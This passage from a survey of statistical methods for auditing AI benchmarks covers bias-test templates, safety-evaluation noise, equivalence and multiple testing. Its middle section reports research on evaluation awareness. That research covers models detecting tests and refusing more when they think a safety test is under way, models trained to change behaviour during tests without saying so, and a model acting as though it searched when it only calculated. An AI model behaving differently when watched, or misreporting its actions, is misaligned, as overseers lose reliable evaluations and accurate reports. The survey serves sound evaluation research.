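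The ranking of 14 models changed little after the cleaning, with a rank correlation of 0.915, so the style cues probably don't explain most of the differences between those models. The cues matter more when people train on the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine kinds of classifier on the full set and on the cleaned one, then tested them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the style of true ones. Five did significantly better after training on the cleaned set, according to McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. One of the five rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still worse than guessing.

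### Templates in social-bias benchmarks

Many tests of social bias fill the blanks in a few sentence templates with words for different groups, then compare a model's outputs. This can produce a huge number of items from very little text. One benchmark of gender and occupation has about two million sentence pairs, all generated from a single template. These pairs give precise evidence about that template, but the effective sample size for a claim about gender bias in general may be close to one.

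Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates used in bias tests while keeping roughly the same meaning. In a benchmark of two million sentence pairs, a model should answer "neutral" whether the second sentence mentions a man or a woman. With the original template, its rate of neutral answers was 11.4 percentage points lower for women. With the sentences in the passive voice, the rate was 17.5 points higher for women. In another test, the share of negative traits that a model linked more strongly with men was 21% when the template used "is", 71% when it used "was" and 3% when it used "can be described as".

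They also used paired t-tests on a model that judges whether a sentence expresses a positive emotion, checking for each template whether sentences about men and women received different average scores. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the test's result. Nine of these went from a significant bias towards men to no significant difference, three went the other way, and one reversed the direction of the bias. The count somewhat overstates the instability, because each t-test measures bias within one template, not the difference between templates. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 changes the result without showing that the bias has changed.

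In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for WinoGender and the two-million-pair benchmark, BiasNLI. Paraphrasing or resampling the items changed both the measured bias and the models' ranking.

Those studies used older models. Newer ones are still sensitive to wording, but part of the apparent effect is ordinary randomness. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. Across five equivalent wordings, the answer changed for 17.1% of the combinations of model and stereotype. As a control, they asked an identical question three times, and the answer changed in 6.3% of cases, compared with 10.5% across three different wordings. More than half of the instability across three wordings would therefore have occurred without any rewording.

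Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points across the wordings, but the models' rankings stayed mostly the same. Changing the task format had a larger effect, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped order.

Gan and colleagues also measured how much accuracy an auditor loses by relying on one template. They calculated a bias score from 200 answers per model and compared it with the score from all 360 templates in the comparison. The average error was 10.63 points when all 200 answers came from one template, and 1.86 points when they were drawn at random from all the templates and stereotypes. The templates differed in task, tone and assigned role as well as wording, so the gap is larger than wording alone would produce.

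Averages can hide effects on particular groups. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased BBQ, a set of questions in which a stereotype suggests one of the answers. It used paired t-tests to compare each model's results on the original and paraphrased questions. Across nine models, overall accuracy changed by less than 2%. For one model, however, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

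A significant difference could still come from poor paraphrases. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and an automatic filter checked them. In a sample that people also judged, only 42.6% of the voice changes that passed the filter were acceptable, compared with 92.6% of the changes to a more formal style. The results for formal style are therefore easier to trust.

Two recent benchmarks show that rewording can affect different parts of a result:

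- *BanglaBBQ* (2026) adapts BBQ to Bangladesh. Across three wordings of the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475, where zero means no bias. Every model leaned towards the stereotype under every wording. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, although a change in the software that ran the model may have contributed.
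- *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asks models to rate places on matters such as the intelligence of their residents. GPT-6 Luna had almost no measured bias because it rated nearly everywhere about 5 out of 10. To check whether this held only for the published template, the researchers tried four variants, and none revealed a bias that the original had hidden. But when they reversed the rating scale, the model's refusals to rate intelligence from map coordinates rose from 10% to 61%.

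### Other sources of noise

Even a benchmark without hidden regularities can give unreliable results. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers test attacks on models' safeguards and defences against those attacks. The usual datasets have 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies use as few as 40 of them, often without explaining how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so near-copies would make the interval wider.

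Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail, typically without a confidence interval.

Sometimes even the number of observations is unclear. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) were flagged. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and in one flagged case about half of the responses were affected. The report doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated.

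Small technical choices can matter as much as the prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran one published attack against one model under several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as text formatting and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They also had two widely used automatic judges mark about 5.3 million outputs. The results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. Adding prompts would not fix this, because a judge that misjudges one model's style will do the same on new prompts. They recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence.

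They also make the case for small datasets. Testing an attack can take hundreds of thousands of model runs per prompt, and 50 prompts are enough to reveal a very large effect. This is a good reason to accept a wide interval in early research, but it is less persuasive when two models have similar results or when most of the 50 prompts are variations on the same few requests.

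## Can models recognise a safety test by its form?

If the items in a safety benchmark share a form that real requests lack, a model could use that form to detect that it is being tested. It might then refuse a harmful request that it would fulfil for a real user. The term "evaluation awareness" covers both this ability and any change in behaviour that follows.

The worry combines three claims: tests may differ from real use in ways that some classifier could detect, the models under test may detect those differences, and they may behave differently as a result. People often take evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

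### Asking a model to spot the tests

Researchers usually collect transcripts of tests and of real conversations, show them to a model one at a time, and ask which kind each one is. This is a two-sample test with the model as the classifier. Unlike the classifier in the test for pose bias, the model gets no training on the two collections, so it can rely only on the question and what it already knows.

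Researchers usually report the AUC, where 0.5 again means guessing. An AUC of 0.83 means that the model scores a random test transcript higher than a random real one 83% of the time. It does not mean that the model classifies 83% of individual transcripts correctly. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off classifies only about 75% correctly.

The 0.83 figure comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic measurement, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine leading models in that study reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

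Li and colleagues built a newer collection of 746 transcripts. They assembled 20 questions, including four from Needham's study, and for each model chose up to five that worked best. One new question was whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. Twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

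They also found that a transcript's score depends on which model wrote it. Six models judged real coding sessions that the same six models had produced. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the least test-like, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, and having the judging model rewrite up to nine of the final messages barely reduced this share. A study that takes its tests from one model and its real conversations from another therefore partly measures which model wrote the text.

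Open models are worse at the task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat conversations from Needham's collection. Twenty-four beat chance, when about two would be expected to do so by luck alone. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

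### Format or purpose?

A high AUC shows that two collections differ, but not how. Benchmark questions often have lettered options or a fixed layout, and users' requests rarely do. A classifier could distinguish them by layout alone.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this possibility for probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat prompts, and had taken their success as evidence that models register when they are being tested. Devbunova added the two missing combinations of format and purpose:

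| | From a test | From real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (school science) | Users' prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Users' prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The model was Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the original user prompts, with 1,076 of each. Another language model rewrote only the prompts that could sensibly become benchmark questions. It sometimes filled in an answer, which real benchmark questions don't contain, so Devbunova removed these answers.

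One set of probes had the usual training, on benchmark questions against free-form user prompts. The other set trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. These are the shares that each kind of probe labelled as tests:

| Training | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User prompts | Reformatted user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
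| Format and purpose separated | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe separates the two groups it was trained on almost perfectly. But it had learned to recognise layout, so it labelled 94.5% of the reformatted prompts from real users as tests and failed to label any line from the MuTual benchmark as one. Rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure left almost none of them labelled as tests, so formal language was not the cause. These results come from one layer of the network, and the other layers gave much the same results.

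In the usual comparison, format and purpose always change together, so a model could succeed by recognising either one. Only the reformatted prompts and the free-form test items can show which one it uses, because format and purpose point to opposite answers there.

The drop to 7.2% shows that a probe can work without relying on format, but not that it has learned to recognise a prompt's purpose. All the real prompts came from ShareGPT and all the test items came from four other datasets, so the second probe could have learned to recognise the sources, much as image classifiers can learn to identify which dataset a photograph came from. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue is also a weak example of a test, since little about it suggests one. Neither probe labelled any request from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test, although both datasets are safety tests. Devbunova studied only one fairly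 small model and used only linear probes, which can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way. She does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

The same four groups are hard for models that answer in words. When Nayan and colleagues gave them to 32 open models, the best AUC was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 on the chat conversations but 0.491 on these groups, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 and 0.508. Both models labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, regardless of who wrote it.

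Larger models seem to rely on more than format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models explain their classifications. In models below five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In the largest models, with around 12 billion, this share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

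Many safety requests don't look like exam questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mentioned testing without a prompt to do so. The reasoning described the input as a test question for 34.5% of MMLU items but only 0.5% of HarmBench requests. It suggested that somebody was evaluating the model for 14.0% of HarmBench requests, not far above the 9.5% for WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Li and colleagues found a much higher rate when they asked a stronger model directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled at least 90% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark as tests with each of the questions they selected.

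### Tests built from real conversations

One way to remove the telltale form is to start from what users actually write. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a team at OpenAI describes the following method:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
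2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Count each kind of misbehaviour in the replies. The rate is a forecast for the new model.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers had GPT-5.2 produce replies in traditional tests, simulated use and real use. The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and question answering. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how somebody would oversee or grade it.

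| | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.84–76.0% |
| Simulated use | At most about 14% | At most about 0.05% | At most about 0.3% |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The limits for simulated use come from the statement that all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. Judging by its reasoning, the classifier seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

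A hit rate of about 99% with 5.38% false alarms implies an AUC of about 0.97, whereas the newer model GPT-5.4 reached only 0.83 on Li and colleagues' collection. The real transcripts in that collection included many coding sessions, which are harder than ordinary chats to distinguish from coding tests. An AUC depends on both the model and the pair of collections used, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

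Realistic prompts also improved forecasts in some respects. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, mostly because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

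The method can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and the most dangerous situations may never have come up in past traffic. The awareness figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own earlier conversations. But before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, where a change of style partway through might be noticeable.

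Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can base forecasts on WildChat instead. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own coding sessions

Many safety tests concern situations that have not yet come up in real use, so evaluators have to invent them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. A second model played the user and made up the tools' output. The researchers built this simulation on Petri, an open-source testing tool, and modelled it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

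To see whether the simulation looked real, they compared it with logs of their own staff using Claude Code. They had a language model summarise each logged session as a task and ran those tasks through the simulation. This gave them three sets of transcripts:

- real tasks in the real environment
- the same tasks in the simulated environment
- sabotage scenarios in the simulated environment.

Differences between the first two sets come from the environment, such as unconvincing tool output. Further differences in the third set come mainly from the task. Comparing only sabotage tests with real logs would have mixed the effects of environment and task, just as the usual probes mixed format and purpose.

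The researchers showed each model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test. On ordinary tasks, most models were right less than half the time, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable, and models often pointed out that they were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real logs.

The near-chance result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the two sets are indistinguishable. An accuracy well below 50% would also reveal a difference, because the model would be regularly mistaking the real session for the test. All the real logs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. For the other models, the real and simulated sessions therefore also differed in which model wrote them.

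Making the scenario more realistic may not help much when the task itself is suspicious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Souly and colleagues think some of this suspicion may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use models for such high-stakes work. They add that the suspicion would do no harm if real work included the same tasks, since it would then arise in real use too.

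### Noticing without being asked

These experiments show that many tests are detectable, and that strong models can detect them when asked. But a model may never consider whether it is being tested while working, so Souly and colleagues also counted unprompted mentions of testing. Across their scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. A mention isn't a firm conclusion, and models often went on to treat the situation as real.

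A model may recognise a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite the institute's results for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, it identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but its spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns against treating silence as evidence that a model has noticed nothing. Beam's developers still compare the rate of mentions in their tests with the rate in real traffic, because an unusually high rate is a sign that a test looks contrived.

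A model's internal activations might show that it recognises a test even when its answer doesn't mention one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open models and separated an honesty benchmark from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 in each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The models may notice tests and rarely say so, or the probe may have picked up something that has little to do with being tested, since the benchmark and the chats differ in format as well as purpose.

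### Does behaviour change?

The third claim has the weakest evidence. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. They chose these prompts because they provoked the most talk of testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its capabilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

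This is a correlation, and a request that looks more dangerous could prompt both a refusal and a remark about safety testing. Comparing answers to the same prompts reduces this problem, and the model still complied more often after mentioning a capabilities test (57.3%) than after mentioning a safety test (25.2%). But whatever led the reasoning towards safety could still have caused both the remark and the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had contained none, and compliance shifted, but they describe the direction of the shift in contradictory ways, so the experiment doesn't settle which kind of remark makes refusal more likely.

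Nayan and colleagues changed the framing of 200 HarmBench requests and ran them on 35 open models. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Both statements may simply have made the models more cautious, so the drop with the grader statement is poor evidence that recognising a test makes a model behave better.

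Other studies also disagree. Donnelly and colleagues describe one in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on open models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of the compliance gap, which is the difference between how often a model complies when it appears to be under observation and when it does not. Only five of the 25 models in that study had a gap above 1%.

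Models can also change their behaviour during a test without mentioning the test in their reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models deliberately trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7.0% in the use of that style remained in one model and 65.3% in another. The result does not show that ordinary training produces this behaviour.

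A model that adapted its behaviour to tests would often mistake real conversations for tests. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and the model recognises every test but also flags 5.38% of real conversations, as GPT-5.2 did. It would show its test behaviour in about 54 real conversations for every test. To behave well in tests and differently almost everywhere else, it would need far stronger evidence before treating a conversation as a test.

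## What does it prove when a test finds nothing?

When a test does not reject its null hypothesis, either the regularity is absent or the test was too weak to detect it, and the p-value doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes the same problem in audits of insurance prices, where a non-significant result means that the data don't establish a violation, not that the insurer complies. To judge a negative result, an auditor has to know how likely the test was to detect a regularity of a given size.

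### The power of a classifier test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give a formula for the power of a classifier test. Let the classifier's true accuracy be ½ + ε, and let n be the number of held-out items. The power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

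The formula compares two bell curves. If the two sets of data do not differ, measured accuracy on 100 items varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no difference when measured accuracy exceeds 58.2%. If the true accuracy is 60%, measured accuracy varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The cut-off is 0.36 standard deviations below 60%, so 64% of results exceed it, which is the test's power. With 200 items, the cut-off falls to 55.8% and the power rises to 89%.

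| Held-out items | Power if true accuracy is 55% | Power if true accuracy is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 35% |
| 100 | 26% | 64% |
| 200 | 41% | 89% |
| 500 | 72% | over 99% |

These are also typical sizes for safety benchmarks, but the classifier needs some of the items for training. Suppose an auditor compares 100 benchmark prompts with 100 real requests and trains the classifier on half of the combined set. That leaves 100 held-out items, so the test misses a difference that would allow 60% accuracy more than a third of the time. Near-copies reduce the test's power further. With a design effect of 2 and a cut-off that allows for it, 200 held-out items give only as much power as 100 independent ones.

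Holding out more items doesn't always increase the test's power, because it leaves fewer for training. If moving 100 items from training to testing lowered the classifier's true accuracy from 60% to 57%, the power would stay at about 63%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a similar trade-off in the choice of classifier. A simple one needs less training data but misses patterns that are more complicated.

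Power also depends on the kind of test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used several tests to compare two categories of machine-learning papers, with 138 papers in the test set. Their neural-network classifier detected the difference every time, as did the full version of the maximum mean discrepancy test. A faster version of the discrepancy test detected it only 24% of the time.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the two hypotheses. The auditor first sets a margin, the smallest unacceptable departure. The null hypothesis is that the true departure is at least that large, so rejecting it is evidence that the departure is smaller. The method comes from drug regulation, where companies use it to show that two products are equivalent.

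Suppose a classifier gets 104 of 200 held-out items right, or 52%. The standard error is 3.5 points, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 52 + 1.645 × 3.5, or about 58%. An auditor who had set the margin at 60% can conclude that this classifier's true accuracy is below it. If the margin had been 55%, the auditor could not conclude this, because the upper bound is above 55%.

Many equivalence tests must rule out large differences in both directions, so they use two one-sided tests. *Multiple testing* explains that these need no correction because the true difference can't be both too high and too low, so at most one null hypothesis is true. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the margin with a 90% confidence interval. The result counts as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin, which leads to the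 same conclusion as two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

Huang and Hooker use such intervals to reach one of three verdicts. An interval entirely within the tolerated range is a pass, one entirely outside it is a fail, and any other is "insufficient information". The examples below apply this rule to invented classifier results, with a margin of 55%. Only the upper side matters, because accuracy below 50% is not a sign of bias.

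| Correct guesses | p-value against 50% | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 of 200 (52%) | 0.31 | 46.2–57.8% | Insufficient information |
| 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.003 | 54.3–65.7% | Insufficient information |
| 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.51 | 47.4–52.6% | Pass |
| 20,200 of 40,000 (50.5%) | 0.02 | 50.1–50.9% | Pass |
| 650 of 1,000 (65%) | below 0.001 | 62.5–67.5% | Fail |

Small test sets often fail even when nothing is wrong with them. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, a test on 200 held-out items meets a 60% margin 89% of the time but a 55% margin only 42% of the time. An 80% chance of meeting the 55% margin requires about 620 items.

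Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have met, but says that a margin taken from the data only rules out larger effects and does not establish equivalence. One of its experiments, with 33 observations, found an effect of −0.08 standard deviations. This is close to zero, but the data could rule out only effects of 0.43 or more, so the paper calls the result inconclusive.

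For pose bias, an auditor can derive the margin from the claim. The best possible classifier for telling original items from turned ones has an accuracy of ½ plus half the total variation distance between the original and turned data. No event's probability can differ between the two by more than that distance. This includes the event that a model answers an item correctly, provided that turning the item doesn't change its correct answer. If the best possible classifier could score at most 55%, no model's accuracy could differ by more than 10 points between original and turned items. However, an equivalence test limits only the accuracy of the classifier that the auditor trained, and another might score much higher.

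### Significant but too small to matter

Conversely, an ordinary test can reject the null hypothesis when the bias is tiny, as it does for the classifier that got 50.5% of 40,000 items right. That result has a p-value of 0.02, but the same accuracy on 200 items would have had a p-value of about 0.47. The p-value depends on both the size of the departure and the size of the dataset, so an auditor has to report the size of the departure separately.

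Huang and Hooker analysed car insurance prices from 34 companies in Illinois to test whether a pricing factor partly stood in for the racial makeup of an area. They measured how much the factor's estimated effect changed once the analysis included race. The change was statistically significant for all 34 companies but exceeded their 10% threshold for only 16.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar case about claims that one model is better than another. Oh divided the average gap between two models by the standard deviation of the gap across tasks. Unlike a p-value, this ratio does not tend to look stronger as tasks are added. Oh also checked whether the leading model won on most tasks and whether removing a few tasks would reverse the ranking. Across ten public benchmarks, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of the three checks. On MMLU, the failure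 rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

### Many tests at once

Auditors usually try many features and transformations, and some will look suspicious by chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out that an auditor who runs 60 tests at that level should expect about three false alarms.

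The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these false alarms, but it reduces power. Correcting for 60 tests lowers the power of the 200-item classifier test from 89% to 37% when the true accuracy is 60%. A negative result after this correction is therefore weak evidence that no regularity exists.

A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

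1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m, where q is the chosen rate, such as 0.05.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and flag the k smallest p-values.

Suppose the eight smallest of 60 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0016, 0.0030, 0.0041, 0.012, 0.026 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the auditor would flag all eight. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/60, or 0.0008, so only the first passes. Benjamini–Hochberg flags five, because the fifth p-value is below its limit of 5 × 0.05/60, or 0.0042, and no later one meets its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version that allows any dependence divides the limits by about 4.7 and flags none of these patterns.

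*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) compares ways of searching for behaviours in AI models. With three methods without error control, between 51% and 67% of discoveries were false on average. With error control, only 1% were false, and the search averaged 5.9 verified discoveries, compared with at most 3.7 for the other methods. But on one of the three tasks, the controlled search verified fewer discoveries than any other method.

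Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple testing if the auditor claims that all 60 departures are below their margins only when all 60 tests pass. For that claim to be false, at least one unacceptable departure would have to pass its own test, which has a probability of at most 5%. But passing all 60 tests is difficult without a large dataset.

### Benchmarks that grow

Rerunning the same test each month as a benchmark gains new items also raises the false-alarm rate. Someone who runs an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first rejection, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Stopping early for other reasons can also cause problems if the decision depends on the results so far. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators who pay for each query routinely stop early.

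An anytime-valid test, such as the betting test for the order of a file, keeps its false-alarm rate no matter when the auditor looks or stops. Such tests use e-values, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as nonnegative quantities that average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor multiplies the e-values from successive items and, as in the betting test, rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 20. Each new e-value must average at most 1 given everything before it.

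*Anytime-Valid Tests of Group Invariance through Conformal Prediction* (Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) extends this to transformations such as rotation. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new observation by how unusual it is. The auditor scores each new item and ranks that score among the scores its transformed versions would have received. If no version is more likely than another, the ranks are independent and every rank is equally likely. The auditor can therefore bet that certain ranks will turn up too often.

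In a simplified version for quarter turns, an auditor who suspects that 70% of mugs are upright multiplies the running total by 2.8 for each upright mug and by 0.4 for any other. Each multiplier is the pose's suspected share, 0.7 for upright and 0.1 for each other pose, divided by its share of 0.25 under the null hypothesis. The average multiplier under the null is then (2.8 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the first five mugs are all upright except the second, the total reaches 24.6 at the fifth mug, and the auditor can stop.

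Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz prove that if the suspicion is correct, bets of this kind make the logarithm of the total grow as fast as possible on average. An auditor with no particular suspicion can base the bets on the ranks of earlier items.

Being able to stop at any time makes the test somewhat less powerful. For four upright mugs out of five, an ordinary test planned for exactly five mugs would give a p-value of 0.016, whereas a total of 24.6 corresponds to 1/24.6, or 0.041. A low total is also poor evidence of balance. If every mug were upside down, the bias would be as strong as possible, but the total would still be low because the bets on upright mugs would lose each time.

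The same approach can detect gradual change. An auditor can rank each new question's length among all the questions so far. Every rank is equally likely if the questions are exchangeable, but high ranks become too common if later questions are longer. When questions arrive in related groups, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* recommends betting once per group, because separate bets on related items are not valid.

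Other recent work applies e-values more widely. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers audits in which people choose each test case after seeing earlier results, as they do when searching for a model's weaknesses. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) lets researchers choose the margin after seeing the data. A gap remains for tests of the model itself. Chiu and colleagues, who tested networks repeatedly during training, leave an anytime-valid version of their test to future work.

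### Departures that a test cannot express

More data can't reveal a regularity outside a test's scope. A test of quarter turns can't detect that every mug is white, and a test of word counts can't detect that every request is about chemistry. Even within the right group, a test detects only the differences that its kernel or classifier can represent.

Lawrence and colleagues describe this limit mathematically. With unlimited data, a classifier test measures the largest difference between two distributions that the chosen family of classifiers can express. If the family includes every possible function, the test can detect any difference. Narrower families can miss subtle biases, but richer ones are more likely to overfit a small dataset, so a few hundred prompts are too few for an arbitrarily flexible classifier.

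Adding irrelevant features can also hide a departure from the null hypothesis. In one simulation, Chiu and colleagues confined the departure to the first two coordinates, then added others that satisfied the null hypothesis. The tests lost power as the number of coordinates grew.

A negative result applies only to the test that produced it. Data can support the claim that a particular network could not tell original photographs from quarter-turned ones with more than 55% accuracy, but not the broader claim that the test set has no hidden regularities, because there is no complete list of regularities to test.

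### Planted regularities

Auditors can check a test's sensitivity by planting a regularity of known strength and seeing whether the test detects it. Lawrence and colleagues did this in reverse, by starting with aligned datasets and randomly rotating a growing share of the items. For MNIST, it is possible to calculate what a perfect classifier should score. If a share r of upright digits receives a random quarter turn, each of the three other poses makes up r/4 of the data, and the formula for the best accuracy becomes

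0.875 − 0.375r.

The real classifier came close to this ceiling at every level tested. The two extreme cases were also tested on small groups of atoms cut from QM9 molecules, where accuracy was 50.1% after random rotation and 99.8% after deliberate alignment.

Combining the ceiling with Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula shows what a negative result on digits would rule out:

| Share of digits turned at random | Best accuracy | Power with 200 held-out digits | Power with 1,000 |
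|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.8% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 57.5% | 69% | over 99% |
| 90% | 53.8% | 28% | 77% |
| 95% | 51.9% | 13% | 32% |

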